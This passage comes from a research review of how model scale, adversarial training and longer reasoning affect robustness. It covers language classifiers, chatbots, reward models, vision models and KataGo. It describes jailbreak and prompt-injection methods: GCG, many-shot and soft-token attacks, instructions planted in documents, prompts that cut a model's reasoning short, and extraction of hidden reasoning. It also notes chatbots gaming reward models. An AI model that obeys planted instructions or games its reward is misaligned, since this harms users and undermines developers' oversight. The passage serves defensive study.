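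The attacks in this comparison were also brief. The researchers ran GCG for ten steps on film reviews, spam and passwords, and for two steps on the other classification tasks, to keep the success rates from all being near 0% or 100%. This makes model sizes easier to compare, but the success rates are weak evidence of how the models would fare against a determined attacker. A longer search can succeed much more often. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked two versions of a model that finds passages for a search engine, one of them adversarially trained. A moderate search succeeded 72% of the time against the undefended version and 9% against the trained one. With a longer and wider search, the rates rose to 99.7% and 78%.

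Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly with the attacker's computation. They describe the relationship with the formula

log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b,

where p is the attack success rate, C is the computation spent on the attack, and a and b are constants for a given model, task and attack. Doubling C multiplies the odds of success by 2ᵃ. If a were 0.5, for example, an attacker who succeeded 10% of the time could double the odds by spending four times as much, which would raise the success rate to 18%.

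Attacking a larger model takes more computation because running the model does. To allow for this, the researchers measured C as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain the model. On this measure, a was usually smaller for larger models, so extra computation helped the attacker less. The exceptions were GCG attacks on the password and word-length classifiers, where size hardly affected a, and BEAST attacks on Pythia's spam classifiers, where a was higher for larger models.

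### Adversarial training

Model size has a more consistent effect on robustness after adversarial training. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered. They increased the attack from 8 steps to 64 during training because the models soon learned to resist the weaker version.

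On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training on images tends to lower it.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each round took more. A larger model is therefore the better choice when examples are scarce, as they are when people have to find the attacks by hand. If a program can generate attacks easily, a smaller model reaches the same robustness with less computation. Models that were more robust at the start remained so, but the gap did not widen.

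*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models that match search queries with documents. No scaling law fitted the robustness of the undefended models well. After adversarial training, robustness improved smoothly with model size and the amount of data.

Howe and colleagues also tested whether the defence carries over to attacks that were not part of the training:

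- **A weaker attack.** Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, and size made no difference to how well the defence carried over.
- **A stronger attack.** Training against random tokens gave some protection from GCG, but more to small models than to large ones. Attack success on the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%.
- **A different position.** The models had trained on attacks that came at the end of the text. When the added tokens came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
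- **A very different position.** When the added tokens came at the beginning, the defence did not carry over reliably at any size. This test was expensive, and the researchers ran it with only one random seed.

The second result reverses one from the 2024 report, in which training against random tokens protected only the larger models from GCG. The earlier test used 10 steps of GCG and the later one used 128, which may explain the difference. If so, training against random tokens protected the large models from a short search but not a long one.

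Larger models are therefore better at extending their defences to attacks moderately different from those in their training, but only to a point. Howe and colleagues suggest that still larger models might cope with attacks further from their training. Tamber and colleagues also found that training against one kind of attack did not protect against another. They trained a search-ranking model to resist misspellings and shuffled words, which lowered the success rate of such edits from 94% to 76%. But inserting an unrelated sentence into a passage fooled the model slightly more often than before, 23.0% of the time instead of 21.1%.

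### Doubling attack and defence

An attacker and a defender can both buy more computation, so Howe and colleagues compared what each gains from it. They plotted the computation a defender spends on adversarial training against the computation an attacker then needs for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own curve. If a curve has slope s, then

attack cost = k × (defence cost)ˢ,

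where k is a constant. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence doubles the cost of the attack. Every slope in the study was below 1.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. If a defender doubles the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needs 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much computation to keep a 2% success rate. If the attacker's computation also doubles, the success rate rises above 2%. The defender would have to quadruple the training computation to offset one doubling by the attacker. After ten doublings of the defence, the defender would be using 1,024 times as much computation, while the attacker would need only 32 times as much to keep the same success rate.

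The slope measures how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides use more compute, so attacks can still require a lot of compute relative to defence when the slope is below 1. Adversarial training is done once and protects against every future input, whereas an attacker must use compute on each input. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of Pythia's pretraining compute per email succeeded half the time against undefended models. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute reduced this success rate to below 10%, so the whole defence took about as much compute as attacking ten emails.

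The argument that defenders might eventually win depends on where the curves lie for larger models. In a model ten times as large, each step of attack and each step of training takes about ten times as much compute. That alone would move the curve up and to the right by equal amounts, favoring neither side. In the experiments, the curves of larger models lay further up and to the left than this shift alone would put them, so the attacker's advantage was smaller.

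Suppose, for example, that moving to a larger model multiplies the compute needed for adversarial training by 10 and the compute needed for the attack by 30. A developer who keeps scaling up the model and its adversarial training together then gets an effective slope of log 30/log 10, or about 1.5, even if the slope for each individual model is 0.5. If this continued, attacks would eventually need more compute than the defence.

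This forecast warrants caution because it extends a trend from small classifiers on simple tasks, and because it includes the expense of adversarial training but not the far greater expense of pretraining a larger model. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. A 2% success rate may also be too high for some purposes. An attacker with 50 different spam emails, each with an independent 2% chance of success, would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

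Better defences could also change the slopes in the defender's favour. GCG generates training examples slowly, and methods that perturb a model's internal activations need less computation. A defender can also use computation to have the model reason for longer when it answers, which these experiments did not cover.

### Chatbots and jailbreaks

Ganguli and colleagues had reported an early sign that training matters more than size. Their 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. There were four versions of each:

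- a plain language model;
- a model with a prompt that encouraged it to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a model that produced 16 replies, from which a second model selected the two least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards replies that a model of human preferences scores highly.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the others stayed about as easy to attack at every size. The version that selected from 16 replies was the hardest to attack at any size, but often because it gave evasive answers.

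This fits the view that scale helps when combined with safety training, but the evidence is weak. The study tested only three model sizes, and the trend appeared in automatic harmlessness scores but not in the crowdworkers' ratings of their own success. The scores came from the same kind of preference model that had supplied the rewards for RLHF, so the RLHF models had been trained to do well on this kind of measure. The researchers also found successful attacks that were missing from the crowdworkers' data, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character.

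In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) later examined whether scores on safety tests merely track general ability, using results from a larger set of 26 chatbots. They ranked the chatbots by their combined score on ordinary tests. They also ranked the 21 whose training computation was known or could be estimated by that amount. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with robustness. A positive number means that more capable models, or those trained with more computation, tended to be more robust.

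| Test | Capability | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| GCG | −0.28 | −0.09 |

ANLI, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ are older tests of language understanding. People wrote the ANLI questions to fool the best models of about 2019, and AdvGLUE contains texts altered to fool models of the same period. AdvGLUE++ uses stronger attacks on more recent models. A question that fooled a 2019 model is often just a hard question for a later one, so a fixed set of adversarial examples gradually becomes an ordinary test of ability. Anyone who judged progress by ANLI would therefore conclude that robustness emerges with scale.

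The jailbreak results do not support that conclusion, but they do not show that scale is harmful either. With 21 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.43 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the correlations with training computation are all much closer to zero. The chatbots also came from developers who had put different amounts of effort into refusal training. The jailbreaks were fixed sets built on other models, so searching for new jailbreaks against each chatbot could have given a different ranking.

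The effect of size also depends on how much computation the attack needs. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 chatbots with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Per unit of the attacker's computation, GCG was 19.7 times less effective against the largest model than against the smallest. JailBroken, which needs little computation, was only 2.6 times less effective, and the largest model remained nearly as vulnerable to it as the smallest. Even the reduction for GCG may come mostly from the computation needed to run the larger model, which has 14 times as many parameters and so takes roughly 14 times as much computation per token.

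### Reward models

Reward models, like chatbots, are language models that need to withstand attack. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. During this training the chatbot is in effect an attacker, because it learns to do whatever raises its score, including things that no person would want.

Reward models also allow a clear test. If people preferred one reply to another, no meaningless edit to the worse reply should give it the higher score, and inserting an unrelated sentence into the better reply should not raise its score. Tamber and colleagues tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models whose developers had trained it on 26 million pairs of replies and, as far as the researchers knew, had not used adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates in per cent:

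| Parameters | Misspellings and shuffled words | Gradient-guided edits | Plausible word changes | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0 | 86.3 | 95.0 | 0.46 |
| 3 billion | 57.3 | 68.3 | 89.7 | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 84.0 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 2.01 |

Inserted sentences fooled the largest model more than four times as often as the smallest, but only about 2% of the time. The middle model was the most resistant to all three kinds of edit, and the largest was about as easy to fool as the smallest. With only three models, these differences could reflect the particular training runs rather than a general effect of size.

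Training on examples of the attack made a much larger difference. Tamber and colleagues built their own reward model with 3 billion parameters, and inserted sentences fooled it 2.33% of the time. Adding examples of such insertions to its training reduced this rate to 0.03%.

### Weaknesses that come with ability

Some attacks work only on sufficiently capable models. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a text the model is given to process, such as a web page or an email. The attack fails if the model cannot follow instructions. A somewhat better model may understand the hidden instructions but not recognise that it should ignore them. To be robust, a model must also be able to distinguish the user's instructions from someone else's.

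If models learn to follow instructions before they learn whose to follow, robustness should fall with scale before it recovers. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) found this initial fall. In one of its tasks, the prompt tells a model not to follow instructions in the sentences that follow, one of which contains an instruction. In many model families, performance improved with training computation up to a point and then got worse. In families whose smallest models were trained with more computation, it got worse from the start. But the task measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer, so part of the decline could come from larger models being more confident in their mistakes rather than making more of them.

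The decline can reverse in translation tasks. According to *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (2024), larger models often did worse when the text to be translated contained an instruction, especially if the prompt gave no example of a correct translation. In the Llama 2 family, a single example was enough to avoid the problem. Models trained to follow instructions also tended to improve with size, at least beyond a certain point. This suggests that the larger models had the ability to ignore the instruction but needed training or an example to use it.

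*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) reports that instructions hidden in ordinary text worked more often on more capable chatbots, as measured by user ratings, possibly because these were better at following instructions of any kind. It found no clear relationship between capability and attack success on programming tasks, perhaps because GPT-4, the most capable of the chatbots, could recognise some of the malicious code.

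Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, studied language models that rank search results. The attacker adds text to a document that tells the model to choose that document or redefines what counts as relevant. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, and the quality of their rankings suffered more. But Yin and colleagues note that in an earlier test on web search, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters resisted such attacks better than one with 8 billion. Flan-T5, an older family of models that read the whole input with a separate encoder before writing an answer, was highly resistant. Its design may be the reason, but the two models tested had at most 3 billion parameters, so their small size may have helped too.

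Learning from examples in the prompt can also help or harm robustness. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models could often tolerate more mislabelled examples. Yet Howe and colleagues cite evidence that filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often works better as an attack on larger models. This may be partly because larger models accept longer prompts, which can hold more examples.

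Recent results suggest that robustness depends on more than a model's size. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), hidden instructions succeeded 47.0% of the time against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% against one with 14 billion, although the researchers compressed the larger model to fit on their hardware. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters was about as good at the ordinary task, but the attack worked on it only 27.1% of the time. The difference between the two families was more than three times the difference between the two Qwen sizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to attack commercial models, in which robustness likewise depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

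## Longer reasoning at inference time

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers can vary how many it writes for the same question. Longer chains of steps improve answers in mathematics, coding and many other subjects. If they also make the model harder to attack, then some robustness emerges from general ability, because nobody designed the extra steps to stop attackers.

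Varying how long a model reasons is a cleaner test than comparing small models with large ones. The weights and the attack stay the same, so differences in training cannot explain the result. Zaremba and colleagues ran this test in January 2025 on two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. They did not train either model against the attacks, and except in the image tests, they added no defensive prompt beyond the rules of each task.

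### Attacker effort against reasoning effort

Most of the tests used mathematics, from simple sums to problems from the MATH benchmark. The prompt included an instruction to ignore everything between two tags, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer, so it was unambiguous whether an attack had worked.

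The researchers varied the effort on both sides and measured the attack success rate for each combination. The defender's effort was the computation the model spent on reasoning. The attacker's effort depended on the attack:

- a many-shot attack fills the space between the tags with examples that give the attacker's preferred answer, and its effort is the number of tokens;
- an automated attacker, itself a language model, proposes a text, learns how it failed and tries again, up to 25 times;
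- a soft-token attack, which needs the model's weights, replaces words with arbitrary vectors found by gradient descent, and its effort is the number of vectors or of search steps.

For any fixed length of many-shot attack, the success rate tended to fall toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some tests it rose first. The attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, and a model that reasons very little apparently cannot work that out even if it tries to obey. More reasoning also helped against soft tokens on nearly every task, although attacks with enough soft tokens still worked at the longest reasoning tested. In another test, the model had to answer a question using a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". Longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

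These results hold the attacker's effort fixed, but a real attacker can increase it. The study reports nothing comparable to the slopes that Howe and colleagues measured for adversarial training, which relate the attacker's computation to the defender's. It therefore does not show which side gains more when both double their computation.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content policies, without knowing how much it was reasoning. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

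Finding a successful prompt took 11 attempts on average at the lowest reasoning level, about 16 at the three middle levels and about 23 at the highest. Prompts found at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, 30% at the second and about 20% at the top three. The highest level therefore roughly doubled the number of attempts needed to find a new attack, but 23 is still not many.

### Where longer reasoning did not help

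Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with 35 known jailbreaks. They scored the model on the worst tenth of its replies to each request, and this score improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But when the automated attacker could rewrite the requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning tested.

The researchers attribute this failure to ambiguous policies. In one example, the attacker asked how people used to plagiarise academic work without being caught, and the model replied with general information that arguably broke no rule. Ambiguity plausibly explains that case, but most real policies are ambiguous somewhere, and attackers look for those places. A result that holds only for unambiguous rules therefore leaves out many of the attacks a deployed chatbot has to withstand.

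An attacker can also interfere with the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made a many-shot attack more effective. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Asking for more reasoning helps on average, but at every reasoning setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the most reasoning than on answers with a typical amount. The researchers think the model was stuck in unproductive loops.

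The weakest gains were on images. Attack-Bard is a set of 200 photographs that its makers perturbed by up to 16/255 per pixel to fool Google's Bard chatbot. The photographs also fooled a version of o1 that accepts images, although they weren't designed to attack it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, by Tavish McDonald and colleagues, reports that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning tested. Even this drop may not reflect greater robustness, because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker and longer reasoning also improved accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

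Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs in order to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate its input into parts, such as instructions and data.
2. Somebody has written a specification of what it should and should not do.
3. It knows that specification.
4. It can apply the specification to cases unlike those in its training.

They claim that longer reasoning helps a model only with applying the specification. The mathematics tests already met the other requirements, because tags marked the untrusted text and the prompt stated the rule. They also assume that the model has perceived its input correctly, which an attack on an image can prevent.

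### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of reasoning directly. If a model reached its limit, they inserted a marker that ended the reasoning and asked for the final answer. If it ended its reasoning early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

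Raising the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens made most of the models more robust to two kinds of attack. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time at the lower limit and 75% at the higher one. When users tried to extract a secret from its prompt, it withheld the secret about 60% and 80% of the time, respectively. The models refused harmful requests about as often at either limit, as in the tests of o1 against the automated attacker.

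Wu and colleagues attribute the gain against planted instructions mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow any instructions in the document. This fits the view that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already has. The attacks came from fixed datasets and did not adapt to the models, so they were a weaker test than OpenAI's. Part of the gain may also come from the comparison with models stopped after 100 tokens, which may not have finished reading the problem.

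The result reversed when Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, counting a failure whenever the reasoning contained what the attacker wanted. By this measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Robustness to secret extraction and harmful requests also fell.

Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance to make a mistake. If each token has a probability of at least p of revealing something it should not, the probability that a chain of L tokens does so is at least

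1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If each token in a reasoning chain independently has a 0.0001 probability of revealing a secret, the chance that the chain reveals it is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The decline in robustness with longer reasoning is partly built into the measure, because later tokens cannot undo a leak. It does not mean that the final answers became less robust.

How much the reversal matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants the model to act on it, so repeating the instruction in the reasoning does little harm if the model then rejects it. Someone trying to steal a password needs to see it only once. A request for dangerous instructions may also succeed if the reasoning contains them, even if the model refuses in its final answer.

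Developers can hide the reasoning from users, but this does not solve the problem if the model can use tools while it reasons. In a simulated test, one model avoided unsafe tool calls every time when limited to 100 tokens, but only about 87% of the time when limited to 8,000 tokens. Hidden reasoning can also leak: in a public contest, participants extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

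### Reasoning as an amplifier

To explain why reasoning helped so little on attacked images, McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. An adversarially trained model was trained on similar perturbations, so it should still be able to follow instructions on an attacked image. A model without this training should gain little from reasoning, because its representation of the image is already wrong. Reasoning would then amplify whatever robustness a model already has.

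They tested this on three versions of LLaVA:

- LLaVA-v1.5 has had no adversarial training, and its average score under attack on four benchmarks is 1.0.
- FARE-LLaVA has an image encoder that received brief adversarial training with a budget of 2/255, and it scores 20.1.
- Delta2-LLaVA received adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, both while its encoder learned from web-scale data and while the full model learned to follow instructions about images. It scores 61.5.

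One experiment used a photograph of baseball players with a rude refusal to answer printed on it. A white-box attacker perturbed the photograph by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat the printed words. The researchers then added a security instruction telling the model not to let text in the image influence its answer. They measured the attacker's loss after 300 steps. The loss is high when the model gives the printed words a low probability.

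| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 12.4 | 21.1 |

Only the most robust model benefited, as the hypothesis predicts. But the researchers had also written the beginning of each model's reply, a correct description of the players, so the model could obey the instruction by stopping there. Without this description, the instruction had little effect on any of the three models. When random tokens replaced the description, the instruction raised Delta2-LLaVA's figure only from 11.3 to 12.3.

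Another experiment added computation by repeating a true statement in the prompt, such as that a round soccer ball sits in the grass, and instructing the model to trust this text if it conflicted with the image. With a budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of steps for a successful attack from 25 to 63 for Delta2-LLaVA, from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE-LLaVA and from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5. This again fits the hypothesis, but the repeated sentence contains the answer, so the model does not have to reason about the image. The budget also let the attack on Delta2-LLaVA reshape the ball into something like a cube, which makes the correct answer less clear.

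In a test more like OpenAI's, the researchers used Attack-Bard again and asked models to classify each photograph either immediately or after describing it in detail. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000.

| Model | Original, immediate | Original, reasoned | Attacked, immediate | Attacked, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
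| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

On attacked images, only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly at the 1% level. The two largest models did worst under attack, so size did not substitute for adversarial training.

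The same figures suggest a simpler explanation than amplification, which is that reasoning made the models better at classifying images in general, and a model that loses less accuracy to the attack keeps more of that improvement. The share of accuracy lost to the attack hardly changed with reasoning. LLaVA-v1.5 was 55% as accurate on attacked photographs as on the originals without reasoning, and 54% with it. The ratio went from 91% to 92% for FARE-LLaVA, stayed at about 100% for Delta2-LLaVA, fell slightly for Llama and rose slightly for Qwen.

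McDonald and colleagues also tested a true reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, built on a 20-billion-parameter language model. They hardened a copy's image encoder with brief adversarial training, then forced both the original and hardened models to reason for a set number of tokens before classifying each Attack-Bard photograph. Longer reasoning helped the hardened model significantly but the original little. In one case, the hardened model's reasoning mentioned the distinctive snout of a weevil, a kind of beetle, 28 times. The original model's reasoning described the snout as absent, and its answer was wrong.

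However, encoders hardened with a smaller budget, such as 4/255, gained less from reasoning, even though they were more accurate on attacked images at the start. They had also lost accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers suggest that adversarial training had already provided most of the gains that reasoning could. So reasoning seems to need an encoder that preserves enough of the attacked image, but making the encoder more robust than that does not always increase the gain.

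### Repair or compensation

The evidence suggests that any robustness a model gains from longer reasoning comes from making better use of the information that survives an attack, rather than from repairing its representation of the attacked input.

In the text attacks, the attacker adds a misleading passage to the prompt but leaves the original question and the rule about what to ignore unchanged. A model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to notice the passage and disregard it. An image perturbation changes the pixels themselves, leaving no intact copy of the original image in the input. The encoder turns the altered pixels into activations, and the model's later reasoning has to work from those.

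McDonald and colleagues tested this almost directly by using separate models for vision and reasoning. Each LLaVA model described the Attack-Bard photographs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, classified them from the descriptions alone. One attacked photograph showed an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-v1.5 described a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird after brief reasoning and the right one after longer reasoning. Across all the photographs, longer reasoning did not improve robustness when LLaVA-v1.5 wrote the descriptions.

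A model might do better by checking an image again while reasoning about it, but current models seem to do little of this. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that visual information enters the reasoning early and that later steps rely mostly on text. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found that long reasoning can make models fail at basic visual questions because they increasingly ignore the image.

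In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), models that write out their reasoning also kept much of their accuracy under attack on text but little on images. The paper compares them with latent reasoning models, which replace most of the written steps with a few internal vectors. On school mathematics problems, a white-box attack that added five tokens lowered a small Llama model's accuracy from 41% to 25%. A latent reasoning model built on the same Llama model fell from 56% to 4%. On a visual search test, an image attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered the written-reasoning model's accuracy from 42% to 9%, and three latent models built on it fell from at least 70% to between 0% and 6%.

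Part of the advantage on text could be gradient masking, since an attacker cannot easily compute gradients through a long chain of sampled words. For the latent image models, Chen and colleagues found that replacing the internal reasoning vectors with zeros hardly changed accuracy, so the models' answers barely depended on that reasoning. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports similar fragility in a robot-control model that refines its plan through repeated internal steps. The model completed no tasks under a ten-step gradient attack, while two other designs were far more robust.

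### Reasoning models of 2026

Later studies of harmful requests have not consistently reproduced OpenAI's gain on StrongREJECT. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, succeeded more often when the models reasoned for longer, and least often when they did not reason at all. One possible reason for the difference is that o1 had learned OpenAI's policies during safety training and could reason about them, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had less guidance to apply.

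The content of the reasoning may therefore matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) found that safety took up a larger share of a model's reasoning when the model refused than when a jailbreak worked. The share shrank as attacks became more complex. This is only a correlation. A model may write more about safety because it is already going to refuse.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, put pressure on nine leading reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most resisted the pressure significantly better than ordinary chatbots, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. Because the two groups also differed in training, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

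Some of the best recent evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) report prompt injection tests on Claude models with extended reasoning switched on and off. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against models without additional safeguards, first with extended reasoning and then without it. The first three rows come from the February card and the others from the July card, which covers newer models and used different tests.

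| Model | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3 / 31.6 | 41.8 / 19.0 | 20.45 / 16.23 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 28.0 / 35.4 | 6.40 / 5.06 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 17.8 / 20.0 | 0.29 / 0.49 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03 / 17.44 | 7.14 / 6.21 | 31.5 / 17.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31 / 0.29 | 2.25 / 6.04 | 0.93 / 1.01 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 3.70 / 4.30 |

Reasoning lowered the attack success rate in nine of the 18 comparisons, raised it in eight and made no difference in one. Many of the differences are too small to mean much, but some are large, and in opposite directions. For Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the success rate by more than half in coding and nearly doubled it in web browsing. These tests only compare reasoning on with reasoning off, so they cannot rule out a steady benefit from longer reasoning. But they show that the benefit OpenAI found on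 simple, explicit rules does not reliably carry over to realistic tasks with stronger attackers. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 lowered the success rate at least fourfold in every setting, a larger change than reasoning made in any of them.

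## Superhuman Go programs under attack

Image and language models still fail at things most people find easy, so poor understanding could always explain a successful attack on them. That explanation is harder to defend for Go programs, which have been beating the best human players since 2016.

### Why Go should be an easy case

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board wins. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, not alter pixels or add strange text. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), states that Go has no basic trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because perfect play would leave an opponent nothing to exploit.

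The training method should help too. KataGo, the strongest open-source program when these studies began, learned by playing against itself, a method called self-play. Each side learns to exploit the other's mistakes, so self-play resembles adversarial training. Idealised versions provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real versions can cycle through strategies that each beat the one before, as in rock-paper-scissors, but earlier research had suggested that this matters less as players of games like Go become more skilled.

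KataGo also looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores how the game might continue, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Search is measured in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the search tree. With a few hundred visits per move, KataGo is already better than any human. Like longer reasoning in a language model, search uses more computation on the same problem without changing the network.

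### Training an opponent against a frozen program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze KataGo's strongest network of 2022 and trained an adversary program solely to beat it. The adversary had no access to the network's weights, but it could run the network on any position and used it to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights and trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search.

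The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It lured KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and this adversary exploited a different weakness.

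This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. Training it took just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, or 10% by Tseng and colleagues' later estimate. Its network has about 1 million parameters, compared with about 47 million in KataGo's.

The adversary is a weak Go player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, which ranked it as a novice, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Novices can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

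### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Stones of the same colour connected along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, for example because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. Beginners learn early to recognise living and dead groups.

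The adversary first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. Unless KataGo captures the small group inside or breaks out, the ring runs out of liberties and the adversary captures it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary started building the inner group at move 20 and began surrounding KataGo's stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% most of the time, often until one move before the capture. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur who took over at the right moment could avoid the loss almost every time.

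David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the weakness comes from how the network counts a group's liberties. The network is convolutional, so most of its layers pass information only between neighbouring points. It may therefore count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so a group with four liberties might appear to have eight. Large rings in danger of capture are so rare in ordinary games that training would hardly ever correct the mistake.

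### More search and other programs

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Wang and colleagues also examined ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the move that lost the game. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had trained against KataGo with more search too, and it learned to set up captures further in advance. In a sample of games that KataGo lost with little search, the decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In games that it lost with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had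 lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. OpenAI's tests of longer reasoning mostly did not include attackers that adapted in this way.

Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

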